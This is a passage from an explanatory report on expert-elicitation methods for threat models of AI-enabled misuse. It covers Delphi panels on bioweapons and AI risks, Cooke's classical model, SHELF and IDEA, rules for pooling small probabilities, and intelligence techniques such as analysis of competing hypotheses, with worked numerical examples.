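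Business forecasting provides a more practical test. McKiernan cites a study by Basu and Schroeder in which a Delphi predicted a new product's sales over two years to within 4–5%, while quantitative methods were off by 10–15% and unstructured forecasts by about 20%. Sales staff, however, see the results of their forecasts every quarter.

RAND itself published the harshest critique. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974; published as a book in 1975) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional method until experiments had established its validity. Sackman found considerable evidence that experts' and laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable, and objected to vague questions and to snap judgements on complex issues. Sackman called the resulting agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

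Peter Goldschmidt and Joseph Coates replied to Sackman in 1975. Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies had been poor, but argued that their failings should not count against the method. Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to gather deliberative judgement on problems that science could not yet settle. Coates's defence works better for a discussion of policy than for a threat model. Someone who multiplies a panel's 3% estimate by a number of attempts is treating it as a measurement, and can reasonably ask how often such estimates turn out right.

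Sackman conceded that he had not proved that Delphi forecasts turn out wrong. His critique judged Delphi by the standards of psychological testing and did not systematically compare it with other forecasting methods. His demand for an external check is still reasonable, but few Delphi studies of attackers include seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not.

### Arguments and majorities

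In an experiment reported in 1996, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw other panelists' reasons, people who saw only a statistical summary, and people who simply answered again. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate, so reasons seem worth collecting.

A 2011 experiment by Fergus Bolger, Andrew Stranieri and colleagues was less encouraging. The majority's opinion had the strongest influence on whether panelists changed their minds, with or without an exchange of reasons. The two findings are compatible, because people may use a good argument when they notice one and still find it easier to follow the majority.

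Organisers can check whether panellists revise their estimates because of the reasons others give or only to match the group's median. They can ask everyone who revises to name the comment or fact that prompted the change, and count how many simply moved towards the median. They can also show half the panel the reasons without the median.

Delphi is most effective at reducing the influence of status and talkativeness. Dalkey observed very little correlation between how much people talk in a group and how much they know. About 12% of those who completed the CIA exercise were office directors or deputy directors, and 39% were analysts. An analyst might have hesitated to contradict a director in a meeting, but the forms were anonymous, so the analyst did not know which estimates were the director's. Anonymity is weaker in a small field, where colleagues may recognise a virologist from the way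 she explains a laboratory problem.

Experts still face pressure to conform when their answers are anonymous, because a median printed next to an expert's own answer shows how far that expert is from everyone else. Errors that the whole panel shares also persist, since each round gives the experts only the panel's own beliefs.

Delphi studies also lose participants. The CIA exercise lost 24 of its 99, a slightly larger share than the 272-expert study of AI risks lost. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a biosecurity Delphi in German-speaking countries, recruited through referrals because the researchers expected high dropout. It aimed for a panel of 8 to 20.

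Dropout alone can make a panel appear to agree more. If A and E leave the extortion panel after the first round, the range falls from 860 to 290 even though nobody has changed an answer. Organisers should compare rounds using only the answers of people who took part in both, and ask those who left whether they had given up on the process or run out of time.

### Fifty-nine experts on biological weapons

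In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous, pending an analysis of risks and benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015) that such an analysis would need to establish how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security and how easily others could misuse legitimate research. They put these questions to 59 American experts in biology and security in a two-round modified Delphi.

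The experts estimated the likelihood of a large-scale biological attack within ten years, which actors were likely to carry one out, and how likely attackers were to use each of seven kinds of agent, from spore-forming bacteria to synthetic pathogens. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation of the results to diplomats in Geneva, reported that the experts disagreed widely about the threat after both rounds.

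The panel thought that states were significantly less likely than terrorists and other non-state groups to use biological weapons, and that open use by a state was especially unlikely. It judged religious extremists the most likely users, but the difference between them and other non-state actors was not statistically significant. A modeller could use these judgements as weak evidence about the relative intent of actor classes. They do not provide a number of attempts per year, and the actor judged most likely to attack is not necessarily the one most likely to succeed.

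The experts also estimated the chance that intelligence agencies would provide usable warning of an attack. In Boddie's chart, their answers range from 5% to 75%. For a defender deciding how much to spend on early warning and how much on vaccines, an average would hide the most important finding, that the panel did not know how likely a usable warning was.

The experts were nearly unanimous on one question. Of the 59, 51 said there was a "red line" that research to characterise biological threats should not cross, but few of them defined it. Two experts could both say yes and still disagree about every proposed experiment, so this apparent consensus had little content. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* discusses the principles and safeguards for such research in more detail.

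The survey predates today's language models and provides no evidence about uplift. It is still evidence about the Delphi method, because experts in a mature field disagreed widely even after two rounds of anonymous feedback. Reporting that disagreement is more useful to a modeller than reporting a consensus produced by a fifth round.

### 272 experts on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the panel's answers, other participants' comments and summaries of those comments. The questionnaire covered 24 risks. One of them, labelled "weapons and cyberattacks", included AI-written malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

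Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of people rating each risk varied from 34 to 163. They distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the following five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, participants assigned 21.0% to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks if companies and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI. The average fell to 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

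These figures are likelihoods, unlike the CIA's priority scores. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.0% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but it covers only how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts, not any mistake that all such experts share. An average also doesn't show what a typical expert thinks. If eight people answer 5% and two answer 85%, the average is also 21%.

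The study ranked concern separately from severity. All participants, whatever their field, chose the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That percentage does not measure the chance of an attack. Concern and severity rankings can differ considerably, as with overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

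The researchers set a consensus threshold only for ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to fall on the median itself. They set no threshold for the estimates of harm, where the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the distribution that matters most for rare attacks.

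The researchers describe the averages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer. As a rough check, they compared the estimates with those on forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten. But a factor of ten would allow any probability from about 2% to near certainty.

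Even a perfectly calibrated 21% would be difficult to use in a threat model. The category combines national weapons programmes with lone individuals using ordinary AI tools, so the figure cannot be assigned to one type of actor. A $100 billion malware outbreak and an engineered virus that kills a million people both count as catastrophes, although the attackers would need different skills and probably have different aims. The questionnaire also set no baseline without AI, so the uplift from AI is unknown. Barrett and colleagues asked much narrower questions in their Delphi study of AI-assisted ransomware.

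## Eliciting and scoring calibrated probabilities

Few Delphi organisers test how well their panelists judge probabilities. Three other protocols focus more on how experts express uncertainty. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, the analyst scores experts on questions with known answers and gives higher scorers more weight. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts agree on a distribution in a moderated meeting. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts talk to each other but answer privately, and the analyst averages their answers.

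### From a few numbers to a distribution

Experts cannot state a complete probability distribution, so analysts ask for a few points and fit a curve through them. Suppose an expert on one kind of cyber attack gives a 5th percentile of $10 million for annual losses, a median of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $1 billion. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, passes through all three points and gives a 0.05% chance of losses above $10 billion. Another curve through the same points, with a tail probability that falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in losses, gives a 0.5% chance. The expert's answers don't favour either curve, so an analyst who needs the chance of losses above $10 billion should ask for it directly.

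The order of the questions matters too. People who give a best estimate first tend to stay close to it, which may be one reason their ranges are too narrow, according to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). SHELF facilitators therefore ask for the extremes before the median.

### Cooke's classical model

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question, usually about ten of them. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the score:

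D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds D

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, and p is the share expected there. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. There are three degrees of freedom because the fourth share follows from the other three. The score is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

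Two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

For expert A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) and each inner bin 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45). The four terms add up to 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B's 90% ranges missed eight of the ten true values.

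The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each of the two outer bins. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores only 0.55, because 90% ranges should sometimes miss. But ten questions are a weak test. An expert whose true values fall 2, 3, 3, 2 across the four bins has ranges that contain six of the ten values instead of the expected nine, and still scores 0.10, which would pass a conventional 5% test.

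The second score rewards narrow distributions, because an expert could otherwise do well with very wide ranges. For each question the analyst sets a background range, the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's percentiles, plus 10% of its width at each end. With r as the fraction of that range a bin covers:

information score = average over the seed questions of Σ p ln(p/r)

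Say a question asks for a number of criminal groups and the background range runs from 0 to 1,200. Expert A's percentiles are 200, 400 and 800, so the bins cover 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 of the range and the information is 0.43. Expert B answers 360, 420 and 480 and gets 1.76. If these figures are typical of their answers to all ten questions, the weights follow from the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration is at or above the cut-off, otherwise 0

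Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives 0.35 for expert A and 0.000009 for expert B. B is four times as informative, but A's calibration score is about 160,000 times as high, so B would have almost no weight even without a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product. The final distribution is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. One or two experts often end up with nearly all the weight.

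### The Sheffield framework

A SHELF facilitator starts by training the experts on a practice problem and asking about their interests, expertise and evidence. Each expert then privately gives a lowest and highest value, a median and the two quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers, shows the curves to everyone and asks the experts to discuss why they differ.

At the end, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can agree on a probability curve without abandoning their own opinions. A virologist and a former intelligence officer who still disagree about a group's chances can both accept that such an observer would be very unsure. The facilitator then tells the experts what the agreed curve implies, for instance a 10% chance of fewer than 50 capable groups, and they adjust it if that seems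 wrong.

With the imagined observer, the distribution also represents someone's beliefs. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* points out that a mathematical average usually represents nobody's. A consensus can have the same problem if it is only a compromise. Meetings also bring back the pressures that Delphi organisers try to avoid, and the effort to agree can make the group too confident.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tested both methods on the same three specialists in motor neurone disease, who answered ten seed questions alone and then again in a SHELF meeting. SHELF did best on two of the three scores. On those two, all three ways of combining the answers, including a plain average, did better than any single specialist. Cooke's weights did best on the third score, the squared error of the median.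 The panel was very small, though, and the specialists had already answered the questions once before the meeting.

Cooke's formula gave one of the three specialists no weight. That specialist's answers had differed most from the others' on four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those questions, the specialist would have received 45% of the weight, the largest share. The three specialists' views moved closer together when they discussed the questions in the meeting, so the problem may have been the scale rather than ignorance of the disease.

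### The IDEA protocol

IDEA's four-step question asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

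lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80/confidence

upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80/confidence

If an expert gives a best guess of 40 and a range of 30 to 60 with 60% confidence, the distance from the best guess to each bound is multiplied by 80/60, or 1.33, to get an 80% interval. The interval then runs from 40 − 13.3 = 26.7 to 40 + 26.7 = 66.7.

This works badly close to zero. If an expert gives a best guess of 1%, a range of 0.1% to 3% and 60% confidence, the formula produces a lower limit of −0.2%. Analysts set such negative values to zero, so the interval includes the possibility that the attack cannot happen, which the expert had ruled out. Rescaling on a logarithmic scale would give an interval of about 0.05% to 4.3%.

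Experts see everyone's rescaled ranges, discuss them and then answer again in private. Their answers do not define a full distribution, because the question does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the remaining probability is spread outside the limits. Murray and colleagues, who follow IDEA in their AI risk models, treat the best guess as the most likely value and fit a curve.

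Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and could later check the answers to 13. Seventy-six people answered the first round and 58 the second, in eight groups. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering twice. Pooling the answers of all 58 people worked no better than pooling those of an average group of five to nine.

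| | Classical model | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert provides | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Limits, median and quartiles | Limits, best guess and confidence |
| Discussion | Not required | Aims at an agreed distribution | Takes place between two private estimates |
| Aggregation | Average weighted by seed scores | The experts' judgement of an impartial observer's view | Usually an unweighted average |
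| Built-in test of experts | Seed questions | None | None |

### Pooling small probabilities

For events of moderate probability, the choice of aggregation rule makes little difference. If five experts give 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 80%, the mean is 44% and the median is 40%. Using the geometric mean of odds also gives 44%. For this method, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

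Suppose that experts A to E put the annual chance of a certain attack at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion.

| Rule | Annual probability | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | $10 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | $22 million |
| Performance weights: 70% on D, 30% on B | 0.72% | $72 million |
| Mean | 2.23% | $223 million |
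| Performance weights: 70% on E, 30% on B | 7.02% | $702 million |

The mean is 22 times the median, and E alone accounts for 2 of its 2.23 percentage points. Performance weighting can produce almost any value within the experts' range, depending on which experts did well on the seed questions.

The mean makes sense if each expert has an equal chance of being right, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10% adds 2 percentage points to the combined probability. The geometric mean suits a panel whose members all make noisy estimates of the same number and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. But a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median doesn't depend on how far E is from the rest, which is helpful if E misread the question but harmful if E knows about an attack that never became public. An analyst should choose the rule before seeing the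 answers and publish the individual estimates, so that readers can try the other rules.

Ranges raise a similar problem. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 groups and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the percentiles gives 45 to 55, which neither expert believes. Averaging the two distributions instead keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaged percentiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 professional studies. IDEA still recommends averaging percentiles. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed, but accepts the method because it is simple and easy to interpret.

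### Do performance weights predict better?

The early evidence for Cooke's weights was partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparisons with equal weights scored the pools by Cooke's own measure, the product of calibration and information, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Scored this way, weighted pools beat equal weights in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

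A fairer test scores the pool on questions not used to set the weights. Robert Clemen proposed leaving out one seed question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. He gave the example of a coin that one expert thinks has an 80% chance of heads and another thinks has a 20% chance. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast rises to 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail, which it gives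 only a 32% chance. Removing a question always shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on it.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of it scoring higher in at least that many would be about 0.001. Its combined score was typically 1.44 times as high, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used for both weighting and testing.

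That advantage came entirely from greater informativeness. On new questions, the weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. This is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is more dangerous for someone modelling catastrophic attacks, because a narrower distribution may exclude the outcomes that contribute most of the expected harm.

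The test also relies on Cooke's own scoring, and Cooke is one of its two authors. A result from an earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues avoids that problem. The weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million test predictions. But those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent trials.

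Performance weighting helps more when at least one expert is well calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's studies, its typical advantage over equal weighting was a factor of 1.54 when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 1.14 when no expert scored that high. The San Diego study did worse with performance weights at every size of training set. An analyst can run the same split test on a new panel and use equal weights if the performance weights fail it.

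### Overconfidence and training

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports similar results from other research, in which people's 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 65% of the time.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the questions, since researchers like to ask about interesting facts, which tend to be surprising. Experts may also give narrow ranges because they think experts should. Neither explanation helps an analyst who has to use the ranges, because a panel on AI misuse faces the same pressure to sound knowledgeable and even less familiar questions.

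Reputation is a poor predictor of accuracy. Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Men's 80% intervals contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%, yet the experts whom participants nominated included twice as many men as women. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

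Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that selection and training help. In a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from more than 3,000 volunteers based on their scores. Colson and Cooke compare this to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. The project also assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training on subjects such as base rates and averaging. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than an untrained group's in each of four years.

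These forecasters answered many questions about current events and soon learned the results, which is practice nobody gets on engineered epidemics. Mistakes about very small probabilities also barely change Brier scores, so a forecaster could improve their tournament score by 10% and still overestimate the probability of a rare attack tenfold. Training is cheap enough to be worth giving to any panel, but it cannot make up for missing evidence about attackers.

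### Seed questions about attackers

Analysts can write seed questions about some parts of a threat model. They can ask how many ransomware attacks a government recorded last year, what share of a set of hacking exercises a new AI model solved, or how many participants in an unpublished laboratory trial completed a task. The experts must not already know the answers, which rules out famous cases.

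Incomplete records of attacks are hard to use for scoring experts. If an analyst treats a police count of extortion groups as the right answer, an expert who knows about groups missing from the count will score worse than one who has memorised the police report. Questions about an AI model's test scores have reliable answers, but they measure how closely an expert follows AI research, which has little to do with judging what a criminal gang could do with the model.

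Calleo's paper includes two panels on this kind of question. In one, a study of political violence, 15 experts answered 21 seed questions on attacks, insurgencies and conflicts in different regions and periods. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. The formula still had to divide the weight among them, and it gave one expert 98%.

Those scores exaggerate the evidence against the experts, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Eight of the 21 concerned the number of terrorist attacks in each region in 2016, so an expert who failed to anticipate a worldwide surge could miss all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the scores by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated.

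In the second panel, on terrorism and conflict, the correction raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, from failing the 5% test to passing it. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the questions were related, the score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145. Adding questions of the same type would help only up to a point. If every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number would be worth at most about 15 independent questions. Analysts should therefore ask about a mix of regions, periods and kinds of quantity.

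Seed questions about intent are much harder to write, because the analyst must know the answer, and few people outside a terrorist group know whether it considered a biological weapon and gave up the idea. Court records, defectors and opened archives sometimes reveal past intentions, but mostly those of groups that the police caught or states that have since changed. The reasons these groups and states had for holding back may not apply to a group with a capable AI model.

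For the strongest attackers, even estimates of capability cannot be checked. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic uplift study of a top state agency attacking an espionage target. An expert's good score on questions about ordinary ransomware is weak evidence that they can judge such an agency's capabilities, and weaker evidence that they can judge its leaders' intent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes validation without ground truth as an unsolved problem for AI risk models generally.

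An analyst can limit the damage by using performance weights only for factors that resemble the seed questions. For example, a panel might weight experts by their seed scores when estimating the success rate, but weight them equally when estimating the number of willing terrorist groups. If one set of weights covers the whole model, the experts who are best at predicting AI test scores could also have the most influence on the estimated number of groups.

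### One chance in a hundred or one in a thousand

To estimate the probability of rare attacks, experts must distinguish between probabilities that feel much the same. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes an exercise in which people imagined they were taxi drivers planning a trip to Heathrow Airport. One group first gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and the other first gave a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. People seem to have used the same idea of "very unlikely" for both questions.

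Seed questions help little in assessing experts' judgments about extreme tails. Cooke's standard score checks how often the truth falls in the outer 5% at each end, but not how an expert distributes probability within that 5%. An expert with a perfect record could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the most extreme 0.1%.

Scoring yes-or-no forecasts of rare events takes a very large number of questions. Suppose one expert gives 1% to each of ten unrelated events, and another gives 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is, so seeing none happen barely favours the second expert. Even if the first expert is right, it takes 299 such questions to have a 95% chance that at least one event happens, and waiting for real attacks would take far longer.

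Changing the question format may help a little. An analyst can ask whether the attack is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 balls, then repeat the question with an urn of 1,000. Asking for the number of successes in 10,000 attempts avoids decimals, although the neurological panel shows that an unfamiliar scale can also cause mistakes. Splitting the attack into steps lets experts estimate probabilities in a range they know better. But three steps at 10% each give 0.1%, while three at 20% give 0.8%, so doubling each answer raises the result from one in a thousand to nearly one in a hundred.

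The analyst should then check whether the difference would change the decision. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and reliably prevents a $10 billion attack is worth buying if the annual chance of the attack is 1%, because the expected annual loss is $100 million. At 0.1%, the expected annual loss is $10 million, so the safeguard costs five times what it saves.

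## Methods of intelligence analysis for judging intent

Intelligence analysts regularly judge what hidden adversaries want, and often never learn whether they were right. Threat modellers have the same problem when they judge intent, and they can write fewer seed questions about it than about any other subject.

### Signs of intent

Analysts infer a group's aims from what it says, what it teaches its members, whom it recruits, what it buys and what it has done before. All of these can mislead. A leader's speech may be aimed at donors. Doctrine, the written rules for how an army or movement plans to fight, is harder to fake because people train by it, but it doesn't show whether the group will start fighting. A religious sect that begins recruiting microbiologists deserves a closer look, though it may be hiring them for a clinic. Past behaviour is a good guide to what extortion gangs will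 do because they repeat themselves, but it is little help in predicting a group's first attack.

Purchases are often ambiguous. Breweries and weapons makers, for example, both need fermenters. Suppose that one in 10,000 buyers of a certain fermenter wants it for a weapon, and that such buyers are 50 times as likely as the rest to pay through a front company. Even then, only about one in 200 buyers who use a front company wants the fermenter for a weapon.

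Capability is usually easier to observe than intent. A weapons laboratory takes years to build and has a site, staff and budget that analysts can look for. Leaders, however, can change their minds quickly, hide their plans from their own deputies, or not yet have decided what to do. AI may make capability harder to observe too, since someone who downloads a model needs no building and leaves few purchase records.

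Analysts can also misjudge intent through mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as the analyst would. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) lists mirror-imaging among the reasons why researchers may misjudge how people will misuse AI. It also describes a security forecast from the 1980s that went wrong. US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

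Another error is to infer intent from capability. It is prudent for a general to prepare for everything a neighbour could do, but a modeller who counts every capable person as a likely attacker leaves intent out of the risk calculation. Confirmation bias leads analysts to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and discount the rest. Deception makes these errors worse, partly because an analyst who expects it can treat any missing evidence as proof of good concealment.

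### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had kept his enemies unsure whether he had such weapons partly to deter Iran.

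The analysts judged Saddam's intentions more accurately than his capabilities. They knew he had built weapons of mass destruction before and had lied to inspectors, so they read ambiguous purchases, such as aluminium tubes that suited artillery rockets, as signs of a nuclear programme. Mirror-imaging probably contributed. A Western official with nothing to hide would have given inspectors full access to avoid an invasion, so analysts took Saddam's evasions as a sign of guilt. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

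Authorities underestimated the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Its leader preached about a coming apocalypse, and the sect recruited young scientists and bought chemicals through front companies. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police suspected a local man who kept pesticides at home and whose wife was among the injured. In March 1995 the sect attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. US Senate investigators later found that American intelligence agencies had given the sect almost no attention.

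Most of the signs of Aum Shinrikyo's intent had been visible, but few people were looking for them in a religious organisation. If a panel had been asked in 1993 to estimate the chance of a chemical attack by each known terrorist group, it would probably have left Aum off the list. The sect's earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin had failed, which also shows how far intent can exceed capability.

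The Iraq estimate led to written standards for American analysts. In *Better Together*, 15 raters used these standards to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, and the paper recommends using at least three raters for each report.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The US government also made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version with eight steps.

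Suppose an AI developer notices that a user keeps asking a model to find weaknesses in a regional electricity company's network. The analyst first lists every plausible explanation of who the user is: an extortion gang, a state agency that wants lasting access, or a security tester the company has hired. The analyst then lists the relevant evidence.

The analyst then draws a matrix and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The percentages in brackets are invented figures for the share of such users who would behave this way, and are not part of ACH.

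| Evidence | Extortion gang | State agency | Hired tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have the company's permission | 1 (90%) | 1 (90%) | 1 (90%) |
| Pays with a stolen card | 2 (50%) | 0 (30%) | −2 (1%) |
| Keeps office hours for six weeks | −1 (30%) | 1 (60%) | 2 (70%) |
| Asks how to stay unnoticed for months | −1 (30%) | 2 (80%) | −1 (20%) |
| Asks for customers' billing records | 1 (40%) | −1 (20%) | 0 (30%) |
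| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −3 |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses, such as the claim of permission, which a liar would also make. In the fifth, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. The state agency hypothesis ranks first because it has the least evidence against it.

The sixth step tests how much this result depends on a few doubtful ratings. If extortion gangs also employ people who work regular hours, the gang's rating for office hours rises from −1 to 0, and the gang ties with the state agency. The analyst then reports the conclusion and lists signs to watch for, such as a search for backup servers, which would point to extortion.

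The method forces the analyst to consider more than one explanation, and a colleague can see which ratings produced the answer. But it has no step for base rates. Say that in past investigations of similar accounts, 80% of users belonged to gangs, 5% to state agencies and 15% to hired testers. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these shares by the probabilities of the remaining four pieces of evidence:

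gang: 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0144

state agency: 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.00144

hired tester: 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.000063

Dividing each by the total gives a 91% chance of a gang, 9% of a state agency and 0.4% of a tester. The evidence does favour the state agency, which would have a 61% chance if all three had been equally common at the start. ACH picks up the direction of the evidence and misses how rare such agencies are among these users. (The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each hypothesis, which is doubtful for a user who is careful in everything.)

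Ignoring the positive ratings can also produce odd results. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis fits four pieces of evidence very well and a fifth very badly, so it scores −2. It ranks below a hypothesis that the fifth piece mildly contradicts and the other four barely support or don't bear on at all.

### Controlled tests

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. By Bayes' theorem, the right answer had a probability of 46%.

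Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH (36%) chose the right tribe, compared with eight of 24 in the other group (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Only three of the ACH users took the population shares into account, while 13 of the 25 untrained analysts did.

ACH users were more likely to consider all the evidence, to think about which facts distinguished between the tribes, and to test their conclusions against other assumptions. They were also less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The researchers found no such mismatch among the 16 untrained analysts they could check. Only five ACH users followed the rule of counting just the negative evidence.

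Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave, so their paper is not an independent test. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that chance could explain. Random numbers would have given an error of 0.33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more than training had. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the overall error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 brought the reduction to 61%. Part of that gain is a mechanical effect of averaging, which also reduces the error of random numbers. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers.

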